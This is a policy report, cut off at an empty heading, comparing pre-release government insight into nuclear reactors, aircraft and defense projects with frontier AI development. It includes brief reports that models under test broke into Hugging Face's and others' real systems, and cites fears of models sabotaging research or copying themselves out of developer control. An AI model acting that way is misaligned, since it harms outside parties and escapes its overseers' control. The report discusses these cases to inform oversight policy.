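# Government insight into products before release: nuclear, defense and aircraft precedents for frontier AI

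## What government insight before release means, and where it exists

Government insight means that public officials can see a product's design, test results and problems while a company is still developing it, without directing the company's work. American officials have long had it in three industries. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meet reactor developers before they apply for a licence. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follow an aircraft design from its early plans to its test flights. In defense contracting, military officers and civil servants sit in on reviews of weapons that exist only as drawings and prototypes.

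There is no settled arrangement of this kind for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A private company can develop one without a government order or a licence, so officials have neither a contract nor an application through which to follow its development. Whether the older industries' methods could work for frontier AI depends partly on what power a government wants over the developer, and "oversight" can refer to several different powers.

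### Insight, oversight and approval

NASA's handbook for software projects separates two of these powers. Insight, as NASA uses the term, means tracking metrics and milestones that the customer has chosen and the contract names. It can range from reading a quarterly report to being present while the supplier runs its tests. At a minimum, agency staff must be able to follow how the supplier integrates the software, judge whether its checks are adequate, read its engineers' studies comparing alternative designs, audit its working process, and attend its technical meetings. Discussion at those meetings often gives a fuller picture of the design than the written reports do.

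Oversight goes further than insight by adding the power to direct or correct the developer's work. For NASA, it implies active supervision of how a contractor works and makes decisions. Pre-market approval is a separate requirement that a government body agree before a product may be sold or used.

A government can have insight into a product without having authority over it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use in-house. But it sets no minimum standard for the safety plan that a company must write and follow (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Officials may learn from such a report that a plan is weak and still have no say over what goes into it.

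Oversight without pre-market approval is common wherever the government buys things. NASA can supervise a software supplier closely under a contract, yet the supplier does not need NASA's agreement before it sells other software to other customers. (Oversight without insight is not possible on this definition, since nobody can correct work they cannot see.)

The first aircraft design that the US government certified is the best example of approval without insight into development. The Buhl company applied for a certificate for its Airster, an open three-seat biplane, on January 31, 1927, and received it on March 29. According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, manufacturers at the time had to submit drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. Officials then compared an actual airplane with the papers and flight-tested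 it. They could refuse the certificate, but under the rules they had no role in anything before the application.

Many regulators combine these powers. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing, and they cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts drug trials with AI because the drug regulator can see into the phase in which the risks are least understood. A country could choose early insight into AI models without also requiring a licence to release them, but its officials could then ask questions and raise an alarm without being able to stop a launch.

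### Licensor, certifier and customer

The federal government examines unfinished products in three roles. As a licensor, it decides whether a company may build and run a facility. As a certifier, it determines whether a design meets published safety rules. As a customer, it pays for the work.

The licensor's role grew out of a government monopoly. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to commercial nuclear power and gave the AEC two jobs, to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, a growing number of critics during the 1960s called the AEC's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants, and by 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the two jobs in separate agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy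 Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It split the AEC into the NRC, which regulates, and a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Both new agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy.

Aviation came under federal rules partly because industry leaders urged Congress to act. They believed that the airplane would not reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926, and a new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce issued the first regulations on the last day of that year. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Secretary of Commerce demand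 "full particulars of the design and of the calculations" behind a new aircraft before registering it, and accept reports from qualified people whom the manufacturer employed. The type certificate, which is the government's approval of an aircraft design, dates from these first regulations. A manufacturer could do without one, but then each airplane had to go through the analysis and tests that a certified design went through once. Congress created the agency that is now the FAA in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and the FAA issues type certificates today.

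The military was buying warships and aircraft before the Department of Defense existed. Unlike a buyer of ordinary goods, who can inspect them on delivery, a buyer of warships or bombers often has to commit money years before there is anything to inspect, and the final price may depend on what the work costs. As the country rearmed before the Second World War, an act of June 28, 1940 authorized negotiated contracts for naval vessels and aircraft and provided for the inspection of the contractors' records and property (U.S. Code, 1958). The National Security Act of 1947 brought the armed services together under a Secretary of Defense. Amendments in 1949 gave the Department of Defense its name, and since 2025 the government has also called it the Department of War. The right to inspect still depends on the contract, and the U.S. Code (2019) lets the head of a defense agency inspect the plant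 and audit the records of companies on cost-reimbursement contracts and several similar kinds.

Each position also gives officials interests that can conflict with careful scrutiny. The best-known case is the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the 1926 act also made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for fostering air commerce while the department certified aircraft. A military service that wants a weapon soon has reason to tolerate problems its contractor reports. A government would repeat the AEC's arrangement if the same office promoted the national AI industry and examined its unreleased models.

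### How a company makes a frontier model

Frontier models are a type of foundation model, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) defines as a single AI model "capable of a wide range of tasks." The same model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions.

The work begins with pretraining. Engineers run huge amounts of text, computer code and often images through a neural network, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of how each document continues. This takes many thousands of specialized chips and can last for months. The company ends up with a set of files containing the weights. For practical purposes these files are the model, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run it.

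A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In further training, engineers show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people or other AI models prefer, and set it tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must run correctly. This training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long jobs and refuse some requests. Refusal training is one of the safeguards developers use to prevent misuse, along with filters, monitoring and limits on access. Developers may also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack these safeguards, partly to measure what the model can do without them.

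Before training is over, the developer's staff start running model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They test intermediate versions and then the release candidate. Outsiders sometimes take part, usually late and briefly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025.

By then the company's own employees are normally using the model. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside its own company, before or without public release. Its length varies. Delaney and colleagues report about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Companies use these models for real work, including code review, security monitoring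 and research, and often give them access to systems that outside customers can't use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a growing reliance on them for AI research itself, so one unreleased model may be helping to build the next.

Release is the last stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions opening a model to the public gradually, restricting it to approved users, and hosting it on the company's own computers so that customers send requests but never hold the weights. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it judged that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would speed up attacks if everyone had access.

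### Why the time before release matters

A reactor cannot leak radiation while it exists only as drawings, but a frontier model is working software by the end of training, so it can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

In the meantime, only employees and contractors can use the model, and some of them may have a version without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues worry that an insider could use such a version for a cyberattack or weapons work, possibly on behalf of a foreign government or a criminal group. They also worry about theft, although they think a model in internal use is probably no easier for an outside hacker to steal than one on public sale, and may be harder. The bigger difference is in what a thief would get, since the newest internal model is usually the company's most capable, and anyone who holds the weights can train away the safety measures.

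A model's own actions can also cause harm before release. Chan argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do not catch an AI system that misbehaves during training or in-house use. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology must take precautions long before deployment, and Chan wanted the same for developers of powerful AI. When the essay appeared in January 2025, this was mostly a forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One of them was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, Fortune (2026) reported. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging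 Face breach* (2026). These incidents show that models can cause harm before release, even to outsiders who are not customers and have not agreed to anything. They are weaker evidence for Chan's larger fear that a model might sabotage AI research or copy itself out of its developer's control.

Even a strict check at the moment of release would come too late for any of this, and it would miss models that are never released. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may prefer to keep a model that speeds up AI research to themselves, so as not to help their competitors, which would widen the gap between what the public can use and what the companies have. Governments would have trouble noticing this. Kwon and Casper find that governments cannot reliably tell which models are running inside a company, what those models can do, or whether the company is following its own safety rules.

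### Four questions about any mechanism

Reactor regulators, aircraft certifiers and weapons buyers have developed various ways to see unfinished work. Four questions help judge whether any of them would suit a frontier model.

Government insight into the Buhl Airster began with the manufacturer's own application, and a defense audit begins with a contract. A frontier AI developer may have neither, so something else would have to trigger government insight, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a model inside the company.

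Officials can gain insight from a quarterly summary, a full set of test results or a seat in the engineers' meetings, but these let them notice very different things. It also matters who chooses the material, because a company that selects what to show can leave out unfavorable results without lying.

Officials with insight into a product before release may only be able to ask further questions, or they may be able to demand a change, withhold a payment or refuse a certificate. These powers can affect how openly a company speaks, since a developer that expects every early admission to count against it has reason to admit less.

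Government insight can fail when the agency lacks money and staff. The Aeronautics Branch was short of both in its first year, when it issued 21 type certificates. The 1926 act already allowed it to rely on reports from the manufacturers' own employees. This saves the government work, but officials then know only as much about a design as those employees notice and are willing to report.

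## Early talks between reactor developers and the nuclear regulator

The NRC often starts work on a new reactor years before anyone applies for a licence, and it bills the developer for its time. The meetings, reports and audits during this period are called pre-application engagement. Developers are not required to take part, but in a 2008 policy statement on advanced reactors, the agency's commissioners encouraged "the earliest possible interaction" so that developers would learn early which requirements applied to them.

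### From a letter to a public meeting

According to the NRC's *Pre-application Process*, a company usually starts by sending a letter of intent that describes the project, sets out a timetable and asks for a project number. The letter is voluntary and mainly shows the NRC staff that the company is serious. The staff then create the project number and start billing. Billing also begins if a company skips the letter but asks for feedback on any subject.

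Next, the company should write a regulatory engagement plan explaining what it wants to discuss with the agency and when. In the NRC's *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017), the staff offer in return to agree on a review plan that defines the scope, cost and schedule and states what kind of answer the company can expect. The agency also needs the company's information to find specialists for the work. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors*, a project counts as active only if the developer has filed an engagement plan or has a substantial history of contact with the agency. The NRC treats a project as inactive after a year without activity.

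At a public kickoff meeting, the company introduces its project to the wider NRC staff and the public. Aircraft makers hold comparable familiarization briefings for the FAA. Later meetings are also public unless they deal with trade secrets or security. The NRC writes summaries of these meetings but rarely uses them to record a decision, so a developer usually leaves with the staff's questions and opinions.

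### White papers and topical reports

A developer can get written feedback from NRC staff by sending them a white paper on a new design feature, an unusual method or a policy problem. The reactor company X-energy asked whether its application could refer to a white paper instead of listing the same industry standards again. In the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Draft ISG DANU-ISG-2022-01*, the staff answered that they do not formally approve white papers and that companies have not usually written them for that purpose.

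In a regulatory gap analysis, which is one kind of white paper, the developer lists the rules from which it will want an exemption, such as the one setting how many armed guards a site must have. It can also propose that the commissioners issue an order written for its case. Much of the NRC's rulebook grew out of experience with water-cooled reactors, and some of it makes little sense for a reactor that uses liquid metal or helium. Through the analysis, the company learns early which requests will be difficult, and the NRC can see where its rules do not fit the technology.

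A topical report is a more formal document on one safety topic, such as a developer's method for choosing which accidents to analyze or for calculating the radioactive material that an accident could release. The NRC staff review it once and respond with a safety evaluation, which contains their findings and any conditions. When a full application arrives, reviewers can rely on those findings as long as the application matches what the staff approved. The same is true of a later application for a design certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design for use at many sites.

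The NRC's roadmap describes several degrees of commitment. Initial feedback may be no more than one staff member's view in a meeting, and it does not bind the agency even when it comes in a letter. In a conditional finding, the staff accept a feature or method provided that a later test or analysis gives the expected result. In a conclusive finding, they accept it on existing evidence. The staff do not expect to reopen either kind of finding unless the design changes in a way that undermines it. But the commissioners can still disagree, and opponents may be able to challenge the finding at a licensing hearing. Only a final agency position, such as a regulation or an issued licence, commits the NRC as a whole.

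### Audits and fuel tests

White papers and topical reports contain what the company chose to write, but in an audit the staff look at the material behind them, such as the probabilistic risk assessment, a study of how likely various accidents are and how much harm they would do. The NRC's *Review of Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Advanced Reactor Applications* (2024), its current guidance for developers and staff, provides for an audit of the peer review of this study, including how the company dealt with the reviewers' criticisms. The developer gets feedback on problems it should fix before applying.

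Near the end of the process, the staff can also carry out a readiness assessment, checking the draft application for missing information and unexpected technical problems. The developer gets a list of observations but no promise that the NRC will accept the finished application.

The regulator pays special attention to fuel. A developer has to show that fuel made to a given specification will behave as the safety analysis predicts, both in normal operation and in accidents. Under the 2024 guidance, the staff consider the company's test plan, may observe the tests, though not routinely, and then verify the results. The roadmap encourages developers to share their research plans early, partly so that the agency can decide which tests to watch and which test facilities to inspect. An observer might notice something a report would leave out, such as a failed run that the company repeated.

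### What the developer gets in return

In the draft paper *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), NRC staff offered developers that completed the whole pre-application program a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one, depending on the complexity of the design. The initial check that the application was complete enough to review could take as little as two weeks. In exchange, the company had to answer the staff's questions on time and avoid substantive changes to the application after submitting it. The design also should not change significantly between the early talks and the application.

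The NRC kept these terms in its final guidance of March 2024, though with more cautious wording. The staff had written in the draft that they "will" set a shorter schedule, and the final version is that completing the program "would allow" them to. A developer that does only part of it may still get a smaller reduction. (The guidance is DANU-ISG-2022-01, but some NRC web pages misprint the number as 2022-05.)

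Besides saving time, early talks let a developer hear objections to its test plan before testing begins, which matters because tests of new materials can take years. The regulator's staff also get to know an unfamiliar design before the formal review period starts.

Not everyone in the industry regards the guidance as voluntary. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies complained that it referred to well over 100 other documents, and that NRC staff would use them to impose new requirements. The NRC denied this and added sentences to clarify that the documents were only background. But a company that wants the shorter schedule has to work through the agency's list, so it is under some pressure to comply.

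A faster review is valuable to a reactor company because it cannot build without a licence from the NRC. A frontier AI developer needs no such licence, so the government would have to offer it something else in return for early talks.

### The Natrium reactor

TerraPower's Natrium reactor is an example of this process. It is cooled by liquid sodium and produces 345 megawatts of electricity, which an energy storage system can temporarily raise to 500. TerraPower is building the first one, Kemmerer Unit 1, near a coal-fired power plant in Wyoming.

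The NRC was already familiar with parts of the Natrium design, which borrows from an earlier sodium reactor called PRISM. The agency published a pre-application evaluation of PRISM in 1994. Its staff found no obvious obstacle to licensing the reactor, but the project did not go ahead.

The earliest paper on the NRC's list of documents for TerraPower's Natrium reactor has a file number from 2020. In June 2021, TerraPower sent the agency an engagement plan. World Nuclear News (2021) reported that the company hoped to submit its construction permit application in August 2023 and to follow it with one for an operating licence in March 2026. By September 2023, the list had grown to ten white papers, including a regulatory gap analysis, and nine topical reports, seven of which were still under review. The documents covered subjects including fuel, volcanic hazards and emergency planning.

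TerraPower asked for a readiness assessment on October 31, 2023, and NRC staff spent about six weeks on it in early 2024. The NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024) found no gaps in the information that the rules require, but it listed 30 items that needed more information or justification. One concerned the risk of an aircraft hitting the plant. TerraPower had skipped a detailed analysis of that risk, relying on the NRC's screening criteria, but it appeared to meet only one of the three criteria and needed to meet all of them.

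The assessment also showed how far TerraPower was from completing the NRC's program. The company's draft application relied on 14 topical reports. It had submitted 12, and NRC staff had finished a safety evaluation of just one. Some reports depended on each other, so a delay to one could delay several more.

TerraPower applied anyway, before the end of March 2024. The NRC accepted the application on May 21, after roughly eight weeks rather than the two that the guidance describes as possible. The agency's generic timeline for reviewing a construction permit is 36 months from acceptance, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *TerraPower Asks the NRC for a Construction Permit*. For Kemmerer, the agency planned to finish in 27 months, by August 2026.

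The staff went faster than that. In February 2025 they moved the date up to June 2026, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. In July the NRC (2025) announced that it could finish by the end of the year if TerraPower resolved the remaining issues promptly. The staff issued their safety evaluation in December 2025, and on March 4, 2026 the commissioners authorized the permit, according to the NRC (2026). The staff's review had taken about 18 months, two-thirds of the planned time and half of the generic time. (The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* counts the end-of-2025 target as missed by three months, because it measures to the permit and not to the end of the staff's work.)

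The safety part of the review also came in 11 percent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*, and the environmental part came in 25 percent under, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026).

George Wilson, who runs regulatory affairs at TerraPower, gives the early talks much of the credit for this in *Advanced Reactor Landscape* (2026). He counts more than 60 pre-application meetings, 15 approved topical reports and six white papers. But by March 2024 the NRC had evaluated only one of the 14 topical reports in the draft application, so most of the approvals probably came during the formal review, too late to save much time. The NRC staff's familiarity with the design may have mattered more.

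In *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit*, TerraPower also credits its complete application, its quick answers to questions, support from Congress and President Trump's executive orders on nuclear energy. With so many factors involved, this case alone cannot show how many months the early talks saved. It does show that the NRC was willing to set a schedule nine months shorter than its generic one for a company that had completed much, but not all, of the program.

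The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but not run it. The company now plans to apply for the operating licence by March 2028, two years later than it hoped in 2021, and has started another round of early talks with the regulator. Its new engagement plan partly serves to define which of the work in these talks qualifies for a reduced hourly fee.

### Where early talks fall short

A developer decides what to show the regulator before it applies. During the Natrium readiness assessment, NRC staff did not see a set of technical reports describing the methods TerraPower used to analyze most of the accidents and other events in its safety report. They had discussed some of these subjects with the company only briefly. The NRC warned TerraPower that missing reports could delay the review and told it to include the reports in its application.

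That is a reasonable answer for a reactor, because the company must eventually hand over the evidence to get a permit, so holding something back mostly delays it. AI models today have no permit application, so officials might never see what the developer left out.

Design changes can also make the staff's earlier work less relevant, yet early talks are most useful while a company can still alter its plans. In another draft of the NRC's offer, *Preapplication Engagement to Optimize Application Reviews*, the staff warned that substantive changes "could invalidate the staff’s prior approval." The final wording is milder, but such changes can still lead to more review and a longer schedule.

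The NRC deals with this partly by choosing carefully what it reviews early. The topical reports it suggests mostly cover methods and basic principles, which are likely to still apply after design details change. It has typically declined to make findings on a whole design at the concept stage. A construction permit also leaves room for change, since it approves the safety of a design feature only if the applicant asks. TerraPower is using some of this flexibility. Wilson lists an addendum to the company's fuel qualification plan among the documents TerraPower intends to submit before the operating licence application.

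The hardest problem is that regulatory staff who advise a developer may later have to judge its application. This is partly deliberate, because the review goes faster when staff already know the design. But someone who has spent three years helping a company improve its approach may find it awkward to reject the result, and may no longer notice assumptions that a newcomer would question.

The NRC's safeguards are strongest for formal findings. Managers, agency lawyers and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, review these findings before the NRC issues them. The findings do not bind the commissioners. Informal advice gets much less checking, although it is the most common kind developers receive in the early stages. An engineer's encouraging remark in a meeting can shape a design even if it never becomes a formal finding.

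The process ends with a hearing before the commissioners. For Kemmerer, the staff submitted written testimony supporting the permit in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025). The commissioners then decided whether the staff's review had been adequate, since the hearing is not a second review of the design.

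## Certifying a reactor design before it is built

TerraPower asked for permission to build one plant on one site. A reactor company can also ask the NRC to approve a standard design before anyone has picked a site or agreed to buy the reactor. The NRC issues this approval, called a design certification, as a federal regulation. It does not allow anyone to build or run a plant. But a power company that later applies to build the reactor can cite the certification and rely on the NRC's earlier review, so its application can deal mainly with matters specific to the site.

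### What the company must submit

The design must be nearly finished before the NRC can certify it. Part 52 of the agency's regulations (eCFR, *Standard Design Certifications*) requires enough information for the NRC to reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions." The main exceptions are elements that depend on the site, such as the structure that takes in cooling water.

Most of this information goes into a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes how its systems would perform in normal operation and in accidents. In one required calculation, the company assumes that radioactive material escapes from the reactor core into the containment, the structure around it. The company must show that a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would then receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours, five times the yearly limit for nuclear workers. It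 must also summarize its probabilistic risk assessment and explain how the design reflects experience at existing plants. If the design has new kinds of safety features, the company must demonstrate that each works and that they do not interfere with each other.

The application must also propose the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that will show whether a finished plant matches the certified design. The plant's owner carries out the inspections, tests and analyses during construction, and the NRC must find that the plant meets the criteria before it can operate.

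### How the review works

NRC staff start with the usual check for completeness, called an acceptance review. Specialists then write a preliminary safety evaluation and send the company written questions, called requests for additional information. The answers go on the official record to support the staff's findings.

Staff also conduct audits, as they do before an application, often through an electronic reading room. The audits help them decide what the company needs to put on the record. NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, submitted more than 12,000 pages with its application and gave auditors more than 2 million pages of supporting information, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Gives Final Approval to NuScale’s SMR Design*.

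For NuScale's first design, the staff next wrote a safety evaluation that listed the questions still open, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it. The staff resolved those questions, the committee reviewed the new version, and the staff issued a final safety evaluation report.

Even with this report, the commissioners must propose a regulation, invite public comments and decide whether to adopt it before they can certify the design. They must find, among other things, that the company is technically qualified, that it has carried out its quality assurance program, and that the proposed ITAAC are sufficient.

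### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate now lasts 40 years. Until September 2025 the limit was 15 years, which the NRC had chosen in 1989 so that companies could gain operating experience with a design before its certificate had to be renewed. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) explains that 15 years was too short for that. Companies and the NRC were spending money on renewals that contained few new lessons. Five certificates were in force when the agency made the change, and two others had expired because nobody applied in time to renew them.

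A 40-year certificate could preserve an outdated judgment. The NRC can still amend a certificate when public safety requires it, and anyone can petition for a change. A company can also ask to update its design early. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) reported in July that the NRC had given Westinghouse an exemption to do this for its AP1000 reactor. According to gHale's *Reactor Design Certification Updated by NRC* (2026), by mid-October the agency had renewed the certificate and revised it to match the two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant as their owners built and ran them, which means the certified design had kept changing during construction.

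### NuScale's first design

NuScale was the first company to win certification for a small modular reactor, a type whose units can be built in a factory and shipped to the site. Water circulates through the core of NuScale's reactor by natural convection, and the reactor does not need electric power to stay safe. The NRC certified a version with up to 12 modules per plant, each producing 50 megawatts.

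NuScale sent the NRC a regulatory gap analysis in 2012. Its application was dated December 31, 2016, and the NRC accepted the application about 11 weeks later, in March 2017. The agency planned to finish its technical review in 42 months. The staff issued their final report on August 28, 2020, 11 days early, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*.

But the certification did not take effect until February 21, 2023, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). Issuing the regulation added about two and a half years, and the whole process took more than six. The 42-month schedule covered only the staff's part. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained more generally that the NRC's review targets leave out the acceptance review and any hearing.

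NuScale told POWER Magazine that it had spent more than $500 million and over 2 million working hours, equivalent to about 1,000 people working for a year, developing the information for its application. The company said the first phase of the review alone took 115,000 hours. Much of the money paid for engineering and tests that NuScale would have needed anyway before it could sell a reactor, so the $500 million was not all a cost of regulation.

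### Reviewing an unfinished design

NuScale applied before it had finished the design, and the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes the consequences. The company had not completed the required piping design and did the calculations while NRC staff were reviewing the rest. It had also not finished testing a valve that keeps the emergency cooling system from starting by accident. NuScale's description of the system in the first pre-application meetings did not include this valve, so the staff had begun by learning about a different version.

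When NuScale did test the valves, the results led to many design changes and more analysis. Later changes addressed a problem with boron, which absorbs neutrons in the reactor's water and slows the chain reaction. The emergency cooling system could have moved the boron in a way that let the reaction restart. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues in all, some of which arose because the design or the evidence for it was incomplete.

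After each change, the staff had to audit the new information, trace its effects on other systems and sometimes redo their own calculations. NuScale had asked for 60 days to answer each written question, twice what the NRC proposed, and met that limit for about 70 percent of the questions on the application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues. When the NRC declared the second phase complete in July 2019, its evaluation of the accident analysis was still preliminary. A design change in 2020 then delayed the advisory committee's last review by more than five weeks.

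The agency made this worse by dividing the application among specialist branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant. For example, power supplies are not essential to safety in NuScale's design, as they are in most reactors, but the reviewers of the electric power chapter could confirm this only after colleagues had finished several other chapters. The staff recommended that a small team from different specialties follow each new design from the pre-application stage.

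NuScale made some of the changes to finish its design and others because the staff had raised concerns, so not every change counts as a failure. A review that never led to changes would be quicker, but it would be hard to see what it had achieved.

The NRC responded by asking companies to list at the start every part they were still designing or testing, say when the results would arrive, and report later changes promptly. It did not require them to freeze their designs. This is a sensible compromise for reactors, whose designs have to settle before construction. But a frontier AI developer can keep training a model until the day of release and afterwards, so officials would first have to decide which version to review.

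NuScale, however, thought the NRC had demanded too much detail and test data before certification, and wanted the agency to rely more on later safeguards, such as quality assurance and the ITAAC. The NRC staff saw some merit in this but replied that they had to reach a safety finding on the design itself. Regulators face a trade-off, because waiting for complete evidence gives the company more time to change the design, but leaving more for later means the certificate guarantees less.

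### The more powerful version

By the time the certification rule appeared in January 2023, NuScale had already applied for approval of another version. It had raised the output of each module from 50 to 77 megawatts and reduced the plant to six modules. NuScale said the new version had the same fundamental safety case as the old one, but the change still required a new review.

This review was faster. According to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*, the agency approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule and about 29 months after NuScale completed its application, compared with 44 months for the first version. The NRC had cut the review from six phases to four and sent the draft evaluation to the advisory committee once instead of twice.

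The new version has a standard design approval, which the NRC staff can issue without a regulation. NuScale's original design received the same kind of approval in September 2020, two weeks after the staff's final report. A company that expects to revise its product may prefer this route because it avoids the years needed for a regulation covering a version the company no longer plans to sell.

Familiarity with a design seems to help reviewers work faster, but they still needed more than two years to review a revision of a reactor they knew well.

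### The push for faster reviews

Reactor developers had complained about slow reviews for years. Gilbert, White and Greenwald (2021), in *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization*, argued that the NRC should finish safety reviews of advanced reactors in 18 to 24 months, mainly because of climate change. Companies could complete five generations of reactors between 2025 and 2050 if each generation took five years to license and build, but perhaps only three if each took eight. Gilbert and colleagues blamed applicants as well as the NRC for the delays, however, and expected most of the improvement to come from applying the existing rules better.

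President Trump also directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, in Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025. The order called for fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor and one year for an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC's earlier schedules had been targets that it could adjust for each project.

Congress had already ordered the NRC in 2019 to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology, and the result, Part 53, was in the federal code by June 2026. It relies more on performance criteria and less on requirements based on water-cooled reactors. It has its own design certification, which also lasts 40 years and requires the same level of design information as Part 52. The NRC had received no applications under Part 53 by November 2026.

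In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized and tested as demonstration projects. A company that wants to sell such a design can now cite the earlier authorization as evidence that its safety features work. The company must still show that the reactor meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration project in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

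The NRC then moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The executive order had directed the agency to limit the committee to the functions required by law and focus its licensing reviews on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues, as the NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025) noted. The NRC published its rule on November 17, 2026, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency withdraws it because of significant objections in comments due by December 17.

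Michael Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter that favors deregulation, describes the changes in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). The committee would no longer automatically review renewals of plant licences or design certifications. It would stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years, and it would need the commissioners' approval to begin a general study of its own. Its scope would exclude physical security and emergency planning beyond the plant.

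Wider changes are still proposals. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the expiry date from standard design approvals, relax some earthquake requirements based on risk, and cut routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Another proposal, from May, would create a separate licensing framework for very small reactors and others with similar risks.

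### Will the NRC see less?

The NRC maintains that its reviews will stay independent. Under the October rule, its staff can build on another department's evidence but will evaluate the safety of each commercial project themselves. The agency also argues that the advisory committee will be more useful if it focuses on new designs and emerging safety problems. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The commissioners can still ask the committee to review an unusual licence renewal.

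The case against the October rule is that the NRC may rely on judgments it has not checked. According to the NRC, the executive order calls for reviews of these designs to focus solely on risks from their new commercial use, without revisiting risks that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already addressed. That leaves the NRC limited room to assess the original tests independently. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, and the Department of War may be a customer for the reactor. The independence of the review will depend largely on whether NRC staff ask for the underlying test data or accept the authorization without it.

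The advisory committee could also miss problems that nobody has asked it to look for. If it needs the commissioners' permission to start a study, they have to be willing to investigate a possible weakness, which may be in the NRC's own work. In a 2022 report, the NRC staff credited the committee with feedback that improved their review of NuScale. Under the new rule, the committee could presumably still examine something like NuScale's emergency valves, which were novel and important to safety. The rule is therefore likely to limit its scrutiny more for older plants and for subjects outside the reactor.

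The savings from the change look modest. Gayed reports that it would save an estimated 87.5 review hours and $23,000 in travel per licence renewal. Ending the research reviews would save far more time, about 73,100 hours, but those reviews do not delay any particular reactor.

The fixed deadlines could matter more than either rule. NRC staff needed about 18 months for the Kemmerer construction permit alone. A strict limit might lead companies to finish their designs before they apply, which would have prevented some of NuScale's difficulties. It might also move much of the review into the pre-application period, which the deadline does not cover. But if a test in the fifteenth month shows that a safety valve needs a new design, the staff will have to choose between rejecting the application, missing the deadline and accepting the change with less scrutiny.

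## Certifying an aircraft while it is being designed

A reactor design has to be nearly finished before the NRC can certify it, but an aircraft company can apply for a type certificate with a three-view drawing, some basic data and an initial plan for showing that the aircraft meets the rules. The design may then change for years, and FAA staff follow the changes as the company makes them. The FAA's *Type Certification* (Order 8110.4C, 2023) divides the work into five phases, which overlap in practice because different parts of an aircraft move through the process at different speeds.

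### Conceptual design

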